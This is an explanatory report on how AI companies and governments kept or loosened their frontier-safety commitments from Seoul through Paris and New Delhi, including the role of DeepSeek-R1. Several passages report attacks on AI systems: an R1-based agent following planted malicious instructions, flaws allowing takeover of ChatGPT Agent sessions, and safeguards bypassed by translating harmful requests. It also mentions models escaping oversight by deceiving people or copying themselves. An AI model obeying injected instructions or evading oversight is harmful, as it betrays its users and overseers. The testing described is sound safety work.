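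Meta published its framework a week before the deadline. In it, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the "critical" threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. This is close to what Meta had promised in Seoul, although the framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

Meta defined the threshold by how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. This is partly reasonable, because a model that adds nothing to what attackers can already do adds little danger. But if a rival's open-weight model already gave attackers the same help, Meta could argue that its own model was no longer unique and so fell below the threshold. Meta also limited its protections against theft to what was technically feasible and "commercially practicable", an exception that the Seoul text does not contain.

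Meta provided little public evidence that it was applying the framework. Its model card for Llama 4, released in April 2025, was criticized for being short and lacking detail. Three months later, the Future of Life Institute found that only three of the seven companies it assessed, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities. Meta had published a framework as promised, but it did not fully keep its commitment under clause VII to be open about carrying it out.

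By mid-2026 Meta had published a more detailed framework with provisions on losing control of a model, and had risen from sixth to fourth in the institute's ranking. The institute still gave Meta a D+ and recommended a way to audit whether the company follows the framework.

### China's signatories and DeepSeek

None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, has published a framework, while 12 of the other 17 signatories have. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that Zhipu had indicated it was developing a plan for existential risks, but six months later the institute was still asking Zhipu for a framework. The institute's reviewers called Zhipu's practice of leaving the matter to government guidance "complete passivity".

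Chinese companies already answer to regulators, but passing a government security assessment does not replace the thresholds that Zhipu promised to publish. Since August 2023, China has required providers of public AI services that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass such an assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues point out that Chinese rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophic risks.

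DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments. But in December 2024, the month before it released R1, it and 16 other companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments under the China AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed body. They promised to assess the safety of models before making them public, to keep testing them afterwards, including by red-teaming, and to set up ways of managing and fixing security flaws.

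R1 therefore came from a company that had made some safety promises, even if many people abroad did not know it. These promises were weaker than those made in Seoul. The passages Zhang and colleagues quote cover testing and repairs, and none commits a company to withholding a model that is too dangerous. The promise to assess models before release also partly repeated what Chinese law already required.

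The industry updated the commitments at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and five companies that had not signed the first version joined. The new text calls for stronger assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse.

It is hard to tell whether DeepSeek has kept its safety commitments. Zhang and colleagues mention reports that it has tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but the company did not disclose those evaluations. They also cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations.

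Chinese companies have a local model to copy. In July 2025, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk management framework with "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Like Western frameworks, it covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. A lack of expertise in China therefore probably does not explain the three Chinese signatories' silence. Mistral, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute have also been silent, so nationality does not explain it either.

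### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had published its framework before the Seoul summit and updated it just before the Paris one. Within two months of the update, it released its strongest model without a safety report. Accounts by Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, and by the campaign group PauseAI give the following sequence:

- 25 March 2025: Google makes Gemini 2.5 Pro available free to the public, labelled "Experimental". It claims that the model leads common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but publishes no model card.
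- 2 April: A spokesperson tells Fortune that Google tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming".
- 3 April: The head of product for Gemini tells TechCrunch that there is no card because Google considers the release experimental.
- 9 April: Fortune reports that Google has not answered its questions about whether British or American government institutes evaluated the model.
- 16 April: Google releases a "Preview" version, essentially the same model, with a six-page card that does not mention outside testing.
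- 28 April: Google adds a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them.
- June: Google publishes a longer technical report, which still does not name them.
- 29 August: PauseAI publishes an open letter from 60 British lawmakers who accuse Google of breaking the Seoul commitments.

The lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers and give the dates of their tests. The signatories included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary.

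Google told Fortune that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the UK institute (by then called the AI Security Institute) and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. It also named three outside testers to TIME: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But Google acknowledged that it had shared the model with the UK institute only after releasing it on 25 March.

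Whether Google broke its word depends on the promise. In clause I, it promised to assess risks before deployment. Google says it did so internally, and no public evidence contradicts this. It also promised to consider the results of outside evaluations, including by governments, but only "as appropriate". The UK institute had evaluated earlier Gemini models, so Google evidently considered such tests appropriate in principle. But the institute received the new model only after the public did, so its results couldn't influence the decision to release it. This went against the purpose of clause I, though it did not clearly break its wording.

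The promise to report publicly on a model's abilities and limits has no deadline, so Google's card, published after 22 days, arguably satisfies the wording. A strict launch-day deadline might also lead staff to rush their evaluations. But people read safety reports partly to decide whether and how to use a model, and millions could have used this one before the card appeared. Google called the release "experimental", but the signatories made no exception for experiments that are open to everyone. Google therefore kept this promise, but late.

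Clause VII, which covers openness about how companies carry out the commitments, allowed Google to keep some details private. Google published a six-page model card and then a fuller report in June, so it kept its promise late and only in part.

Google's position is weakest on clause VIII, where it promised to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing its models. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* says Google explicitly violated this clause. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, so it had reason to read the text strictly, but it is right on this point. Even if no outsiders had taken part before release, Google could have complied in April by saying so. It might argue that the clause required only a general account of its methods, not an explanation for each model, but journalists had asked directly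 about outside involvement, and naming the testers would hardly have revealed a commercial secret. Google broke the promise in April and partly made up for it in August, five months after the model's release.

The delay is serious mainly because, without a report, outsiders could not check whether Google had finished its safety tests before launching Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of this is evidence that the model was dangerous or that it crossed a threshold that should have stopped its release. Google also reported more about its testing than xAI or Meta did at the time.

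### OpenAI and the definition of a frontier model

In February 2025, the month before Google's delay, OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, but did not publish its system card until weeks later. In April it released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

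This is a better defence than Google's. The Seoul promises about models apply only to those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and GPT-4.1 did not do so overall. OpenAI's older reasoning model, o1, was already on the market and was stronger at many tasks, and the company released o3 and o4-mini two days after GPT-4.1. The definition does not make it entirely clear whether a model counts if it equals the best at one task, such as coding, but trails at others. On an ordinary reading, though, leaving out the report was fully consistent with OpenAI's Seoul commitments.

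The Seoul definition therefore has the same gap as the July 2023 wording of the White House commitments. A company need not report on a model behind the frontier, even if that model far surpasses the ones that worried governments in 2023.

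## What changed at the Paris summit of February 2025?

At the AI summits in Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, governments agreed in writing that the most capable models could cause extreme harm and said they would work together to prevent it. At the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, about 60 governments and regional bodies signed a statement that left out those dangers. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it. The British and American institutes for testing models largely carried on, but within a year both institutes and the international network they belonged to had dropped the word "safety" from their names.

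### What the three summits agreed about severe risks

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries and the European Union warned that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic" harm through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Their promises were much looser than their warnings. They resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation, build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and develop their own policies in response.

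Governments described the risks in more detail in Seoul, but they did so in a ministerial statement rather than the better-known Seoul Declaration. In the declaration, the leaders of ten countries and the EU called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and wrote only of a "broad range of risks". Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the statement the next day. They recognised "severe risks" from models that could help terrorists or other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and from models that could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both texts. China had signed at Bletchley but signed neither text in Seoul.

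The ministers also planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. This was the closest governments had come to setting themselves a deadline on dangerous models, and it coincided with the companies' deadline for publishing their safety frameworks.

The Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, sets out six priorities, including wider access to AI, less market concentration and environmental sustainability. Its signatories wanted AI to be "safe", one of seven adjectives they listed, but the statement contains no thresholds and no mention of weapons or loss of control. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", which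 mostly means false and misleading content.

Governments left the Bletchley Declaration in place but changed what they chose to do next. The summit statement contained no proposals for thresholds, though some governments may have prepared them. It is hard to accuse the ministers of breaking a promise, because they had announced only a plan and an ambition, but the plan was plainly no longer on the agenda.

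The signatories did agree on concrete projects in other areas. They launched a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest, welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. Outsiders can verify these projects, unlike most of what governments promised at Bletchley, by checking whether the bodies exist and do anything.

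### Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign

The Canadian copy of the summit statement lists 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts 61. China signed, as did India, which co-hosted the meeting. Six of the 28 countries at Bletchley are missing from the Canadian list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States.

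The British government said it agreed with much of the statement. It objected that the text was not clear enough about how global governance would work in practice and did too little to answer "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Twycross (2025), a minister who had been asked about the subject in the House of Lords, gave the same reason in a letter five months later. She added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

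Not everyone believed this explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the text that the government could disagree with. Downing Street denied following the US. But UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with "our US partners".

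The published text also makes the British objection look a little odd. A note at the top of the copy in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", the first of which Britain had organised. The objection makes more sense if it was about civilian models that could help somebody build a weapon or attack a network, a danger that governments had covered at Bletchley but left out in Paris. On that reading, Britain refused because the statement had too little about safety.

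The American government gave no official reason for not signing, as the Law Gazette noted. CSIS said it had reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The Times reported during the summit that American officials had insisted on leaving out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. The final text has nothing on existential risk, but it refers to the environment and the UN several times. If the Times was right, the French hosts met one of the three demands and the United States still didn't sign. The hosts may not have seen leaving out existential risk as much of a concession, because critics were already complaining that the draft was vague.

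Britain refused because it wanted the declaration to cover security and governance more fully, while the Trump administration wanted fewer international commitments of any kind. The two refusals can't both be counted as opposition to safety.

### Speeches, investment and the safety report

JD Vance, the American vice president, made his government's priorities clear at once. He told the delegates that he was "not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety" but about "AI opportunity", according to the transcript in Vance (2025), *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*. He made four main points:

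- The United States would keep its lead and be the partner other countries chose.
- Excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
- AI should be free of ideological bias, and authoritarian governments should not be able to use American AI for censorship.
- AI should create jobs, and it would never replace human beings.

JD Vance also said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", a line The Spectator put at the top of *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. Yet the laws he attacked by name had little to do with dangerous models. They included the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and its data protection law, the GDPR. His best argument was that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents", because small companies find it harder to pay for compliance. That is a good reason to limit safety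 rules to the few frontier developers, but Vance did not make that distinction.

Vance's speech divided his audience. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a rejection of "risk-averse" European regulation. Vance left before European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke. French President Emmanuel Macron said in his closing address that he too wanted to cut red tape, but that people needed rules to trust AI, DW reported.

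The Europeans disagreed with Vance about regulation much more than about whether to race. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, most of it private. Von der Leyen said that global leadership was "still up for grabs" and launched InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that only €50 billion of this would come from the EU, initially out of existing programmes, and that businesses and investors had pledged the rest. The plan included €20 billion for "gigafactories", large computing centres for developing the most complex models, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025).

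The first International AI Safety Report came out about a week before the summit. More than a hundred people contributed to it under Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 pause letter. Governments had commissioned it at Bletchley as a "State of the Science" report, according to a British government statement to Parliament. In Seoul, the leaders said they intended to use such assessments to "guide and align our respective policies", and the ministers looked forward to reading the final version before Paris. At the summit, however, governments showed little interest in using the report. The organisers put the discussion of it in a back room, and the signatories did not mention it in their statement.

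### Did Paris abandon safety or widen the agenda?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who attended the summit, criticised it most forcefully in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. He wrote that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Outside groups hurriedly organised sessions in hotels around the city on security threats and the companies' safety frameworks. The opening speaker told delegates that existential risk could be dismissed as science fiction.

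Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument holds even if access and jobs are important, because the United Nations, the OECD and the G20 were already working on AI's wider effects. The earlier summits had been unusual in focusing on extreme risks with the United States, China and the leading companies all present. France gave up that focus to hold another general meeting on AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh also thought that the organisers had given little attention to the harms AI was already causing. If so, the summit had not simply replaced speculative harms with present ones. The Future of Life Institute considered the statement so weak that it urged countries not to sign.

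France had good reasons for a broader meeting, though. Britain had capped the Bletchley summit at 100 people from about 30 countries, and only ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration. The Paris summit brought together more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate and no means of testing frontier models. At a summit devoted to frontier safety, they could have done little except approve others' plans, and they would have come no closer to having the technology themselves. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned in a speech published by the United Nations against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots".

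France was also responding to what many governments wanted. According to Brookings, consultations before a 2026 international dialogue on AI governance drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help to develop the skills and infrastructure for using AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. Any lasting agreement on extreme risks will need the support of countries that do not build frontier models, since stolen or openly released weights can end up anywhere. Those countries have more reason to cooperate if they also get something they need.

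These are strong arguments for adding subjects to the agenda but poor ones for removing severe risks from it. The ministers in Seoul had covered safety, innovation and inclusivity in one document, and even at Bletchley governments had promised to help bridge the digital divide. CSIS pointed out that a larger group finds it harder to agree, but China and 21 other countries on the Paris list had already accepted the word "catastrophic" once and could have done so again.

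"Abandoned" is close to the truth for the summits but too strong for governments, which did most of their practical safety work elsewhere. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself thought it would be a mistake to steer the next summit back towards Bletchley's goals. He wanted separate talks on security risks, with more technical experts, and hoped that the British and American institutes would lead them.

### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

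The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit to test advanced models and study their risks. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child abuse images.

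The new name changed the British institute's work very little. It had mainly tested models for dangerous abilities before February 2025, and it continued to do so. It also kept studying loss of control, its most speculative subject and so the one a government concerned only with security might have cut. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Kyle had said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", in remarks Ó hÉigeartaigh quoted. The clearest loss was official interest in bias, which some campaigners considered the most pressing harm.

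The institute's main weakness was that it still relied on companies to hand over their models voluntarily. It could do nothing when Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with it only after releasing it publicly.

The American institute changed more. The Biden administration had placed it within a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute's director left shortly before the Paris summit, and Reuters reported that none of the institute's staff would travel there with Vance. In March, Wired reported that NIST had told outside researchers working with the institute to stop mentioning "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

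In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He kept two of its main jobs, making voluntary testing agreements with companies and evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. He also told it to look for hidden weaknesses and hostile influence in foreign AI systems, and to oppose "burdensome" regulation of American technology by other governments, although it had been created partly to build common international standards.

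That September, CAISI took up the first of its new tasks by publishing an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, including R1. It judged them inferior to American models in performance, cost and security. An agent built on an updated version of R1 was on average 12 times as likely as the American agents to follow malicious instructions that attackers had planted in the material it was working with. This is useful safety research, and CAISI could have run the test under its old name. But the evaluation also served the government's aim of persuading other countries to buy American AI, which makes it harder to treat CAISI as a neutral judge.

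Testing of American models also continued. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, and both companies wrote in September 2025 that they were still working with it and its British counterpart. OpenAI reported that CAISI, the renamed American institute, had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute had found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to disclose, but they show that testers were finding real faults months after both governments had stopped using the word "safety" for this work.

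The international network of institutes survived too. In Seoul, the leaders had announced a "shared ambition" to create one. Its ten members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. They later ran joint tests, including one in 2025 of how well agents resist misuse in several languages. In December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which fairly describes the work they had been doing. But the network has never included China, so it can't replace the summits as a place for the two leading AI powers to discuss extreme risks.

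### What New Delhi restored

India held the next summit in February 2026, and the United States, which had not signed the Paris declaration, endorsed India's. When it was published, 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations had endorsed it. Vikaspedia, an Indian government information site, later gave a total of 91. No other summit text has had as many supporters.

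The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, centers on sharing AI's benefits and opens with the principle of "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". Safety came back in a mild form. The signatories called "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the basis for trust and for "maximizing societal and economic benefits", but made no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). They treated safety mainly as a way to get people to use AI, whereas governments at Bletchley had treated it as a way to prevent disasters.

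The Trump administration could sign the text without changing its opposition to international oversight, because the text was broad and required nothing of it. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, rejected centralised governance of AI in his speech. Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that Kratsios encouraged countries to build their own systems on American technology.

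AI companies also made new promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes the Indian ministry as saying the statistics would "generate evidence that supports policymaking" on jobs, skills and productivity. The companies also agreed to improve testing in languages and cultures that AI developers had neglected.

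The second promise may help safety more than it appears to, because researchers have bypassed models' safeguards by translating harmful requests into less widely used languages, and better testing could expose such gaps. But the companies were promising to make their products work well for more people. In New Delhi, they added nothing to their Seoul promises about thresholds or stopping development, and governments did not ask them to account for those promises.

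Stuart Russell, another signatory of the pause letter, thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all. Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, was less satisfied. People in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", he told Nolan, but none of it had reached the official outcome.

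## Did DeepSeek-R1 cause the turn from safety to competitiveness?

The turn from safety to competitiveness began before DeepSeek-R1. By the time technology shares fell on 27 January 2025, Donald Trump had revoked the main American order on AI safety, California's governor had vetoed his state's safety bill, and France had chosen to call its summit the AI Action Summit. OpenAI brought forward some releases because of R1, but most of the officials and companies that cited R1 as a reason for lighter rules already wanted them before it came out.

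### What happened before the market fell

- December 2023: Trump promises at a rally in Iowa to cancel President Joe Biden's executive order on AI on "Day One", as The Washington Times (2024) later recalled.
- May 2024: As the Seoul summit ends, the British government is already calling the next meeting the AI Action Summit.
- July 2024: The Republican Party puts Trump's promise in its election platform.
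- 9 September 2024: Mario Draghi publishes his report on European competitiveness.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, California's AI safety bill.
- 5 November 2024: Trump wins the presidential election.
- 13 January 2025: The British government publishes its AI Opportunities Action Plan.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1. Trump takes office and revokes Biden's order within hours.
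- 23 January 2025: Trump signs his own order on AI.

CSIS considered the summit's new name the clearest sign that governments had moved away from safety. The Vietnamese broadcaster VOV World linked that move to DeepSeek's emergence, but the name was at least eight months older than R1.

Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote his report at the European Commission's request. He argued that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in advanced technology and needed up to €800 billion a year in extra investment. He also criticized overlapping digital rules, including the AI Act and the GDPR. European leaders therefore had an official case for lighter regulation four months before R1's release.

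SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. R1 later made this objection look stronger, since DeepSeek had built a leading model for far less than $100 million. But that is a reason to choose a better threshold, and Newsom had none to offer when he vetoed the bill.

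The British plan, by the technology investor Matt Clifford, was mostly about computing power, data, skills and getting people to use AI. Clifford also recommended continued support for the AI Safety Institute. So the government was already putting growth first a week before R1's release, while continuing its work on dangerous models.

Officials could have been reacting to Chinese models that came before R1, such as DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, but Trump had made his promise a year before V3. Worry about China did play a part, but it predated both models. In the summer of 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a Trump supporter, complained about America restricting itself "while China lights up on this", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025).

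### What ended with Biden's order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. He used the Defense Production Act to make compulsory some of the promises that companies had made to the White House.

Section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies that were developing the most powerful models or planning to. They had to report:

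- their training activities and plans, and how they protected training against sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, including tests for help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and self-replication.

Until the department chose other criteria, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, training a model up to the 10^26 threshold would take about 12 days.

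Section 4.2 required companies to inform the government. It gave officials no power to block a release and did not require companies to publish their results.

R1 would have fallen well below Biden's general threshold. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model, on 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), with 37 billion parameters active for each token. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is roughly a thirtieth of the threshold, and the additional training for R1 was small by comparison. R1 gave critics a good argument that a threshold based on computation misses efficient models. It also weakens the claim that the order held American companies back, because an American company that built the same model would probably have had nothing to report.

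Accounts differ on how much stopped on 20 January. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the duty to submit test results ended that day. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?* called the requirements "theoretical", because the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 and never finished it. Both descriptions are partly right. The department had already sent a compulsory survey to companies it believed were developing models covered by the requirements, according to Inside Government Contracts (2024), so some reporting had begun. But the public knows little about what companies handed over or whether officials used it.

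Much of Biden's AI policy survived the revocation of his order. Federal agencies had already finished most of the studies he had requested. The AI Safety Institute remained because the Commerce Department had created it under older powers, and chip export controls did not depend on the order either. Even some of Trump's supporters in the industry struggled to explain what was wrong with the order. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, told the Associated Press that it was too long, but he declined to name a harmful part and said he strongly agreed with some of it.

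### Who gave DeepSeek as a reason

Trump revoked Biden's AI order along with 77 other orders and actions in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Its statement of purpose justified the revocations by attacking diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", and did not mention AI or China.

Three days later he did give competitive reasons. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) described Biden's requirements as a threat to "American technological leadership" and presented the revocation as a promise kept. The new order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In it, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's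 order and to write an action plan within 180 days. He did not mention DeepSeek. The administration had therefore chosen its direction, and much of its language, four days before the market fell.

Trump first spoke about DeepSeek at length on the evening of 27 January, to House Republicans in Miami. The Daily Wire's *‘Should Be A Wake-Up Call’* quotes the passage. He began with the order he had revoked the week before, saying the revocation would let companies concentrate on being the best instead of "the most woke". He then called DeepSeek a "wake-up call for our industries". He also called its cheaper method "a positive", because American companies could copy it and spend less. He did not suggest that the release was a reason to do less safety testing.

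Trump had not linked R1 to his decision to rescind Biden's order, but David Sacks, his adviser on AI, did. Sacks wrote that R1 showed Trump had been right to rescind the order, which he said had hampered American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. But R1 can't have been the reason for a decision Trump had already carried out. The White House also does not seem to have expected the reaction to the model. Meyer (2025) reported on 28 January that the administration appeared to have been "blindsided".

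Congress first discussed DeepSeek as a problem of theft and chip exports. At his confirmation hearing on 29 January, Howard Lutnick, Trump's choice for commerce secretary, accused DeepSeek of taking American technology and promised to be tougher on export controls. The link with safety rules was clearer at a Senate hearing that May on winning the AI race. Senator Ted Cruz asked Sam Altman what would happen if America required companies to get government approval before releasing models. Altman said it would be "disastrous". Two years earlier, he had suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models.

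OpenAI began this large change before R1. In August 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, warning that the bill would slow innovation and arguing that the federal government should make the rules instead of the states.

OpenAI (2025) used DeepSeek more directly on 13 March, in its proposals for Trump's action plan. It wrote that R1 was noteworthy "not because of its capabilities", which were at best equal to those of several American models, but as "a gauge of the state of this competition". DeepSeek showed, in OpenAI's view, that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". The company then asked for:

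- a voluntary partnership in which companies would share information about risks with the federal government;
- protection in return from state laws on the security of frontier models, with SB 1047 as the example, although Newsom had vetoed it nearly six months earlier;
- a single point of contact in the government, perhaps a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute, which would also check foreign models for hidden weaknesses.

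OpenAI argued that state laws would help China because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. The argument has some merit, since anyone can download R1 and California would find it hard to make DeepSeek write a safety plan. But a state can regulate a business that sells access to a Chinese model within its borders. And SB 1047's cost threshold would have exempted most small American developers.

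The document also contains good evidence that R1 did not prompt these requests. OpenAI wrote that all its proposals except those on copyright came from its Economic Blueprint, which it first published on 13 January, a week before R1's release. R1 let OpenAI present its existing position as more urgent.

Anthropic also warned about R1 in its response to the same government request, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek*. Its main complaint was that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the user clearly meant harm. Anthropic asked the government to test models for national security risks and to tighten controls on chips. Both companies used DeepSeek's progress to support policies they already favoured.

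According to Just Security, China's rapid progress worried almost everyone who sent in proposals. The White House's finished *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It sought to keep federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules, but also said that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws". Both ideas fit what Trump and Vance had said months before. R1's influence is easier to see in the plan's support for American open-weight models, because DeepSeek had just shown how quickly a good one could spread. The plan did not give up safety work entirely, since it included government testing of frontier models for national security risks.

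Some Europeans found R1 encouraging. Jamal Atif, a French research official, told VOV World that DeepSeek had "shown us how you can do it", since Europe also had talented people and start-ups. This is an argument for investment that does not depend on weaker safety rules.

### How different governments responded

Governments exposed to the same news about R1 moved in different directions, which suggests that R1 did not cause the turn.

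The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in a work programme dated 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit. It had proposed the directive in 2022 to help people who sue over harm caused by AI. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the damage. The Commission said it withdrew the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement on the text. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the aim was to make Europe more competitive and denied that the Americans had pushed for the withdrawal. The Commission was also cutting rules in many other fields at the time, following Draghi's advice, so the withdrawal may not have been a reaction to the market's fall two weeks earlier, although the timing makes it look like one.

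European officials dropped a stalled proposal but went ahead with the AI Act, which they had already passed. Its first bans, on uses such as social scoring, took effect on 2 February, six days after the market fell, and its duties for general-purpose models followed on schedule in August. Officials later delayed other parts of the Act.

California moved in the opposite direction from Washington. Governor Newsom had vetoed a safety bill before R1, but in September 2025 he signed a narrower one, SB 53. China, whose own company had caused the alarm, responded to calls for a Chinese AI safety institute by announcing a new body around the time of the Paris summit, according to CSIS. Each government seems to have continued with what its politics already favoured.

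People also disagreed about what R1 meant for relations with China. Amodei wanted tighter controls on chip exports. Others thought the controls had failed, because DeepSeek had succeeded despite them. The Trump administration acted on both views within a few months. In April 2025 it barred Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, and in July it agreed to let sales resume. If alarm about R1 had been driving American policy, the government would probably not have let its main rival buy more chips.

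A smaller group wanted talks between the US and China. The day after R1's release, Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo argued in MIT Technology Review that neither country could win an AI arms race and that they should cooperate. Yoshua Bengio told the Guardian that R1 would make the race closer, and that closer races were usually bad for safety. His warning is a reason to want an agreement with a rival. It is also a fair prediction about companies, where the evidence for R1's influence is stronger.

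### OpenAI's shorter tests

As investors sold technology shares, Altman praised R1 and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". A few days later, he said the company would have a smaller lead than in previous years. These statements are the most direct evidence that R1 changed a leading developer's behaviour, but the size of the effect is unclear because OpenAI had already planned to release its next reasoning model, o3-mini, around the end of January.

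On 11 April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, citing eight people familiar with the tests. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats the main comparison, that testers had six months with GPT-4 and now sometimes had less than a week. One current tester called the change "reckless".

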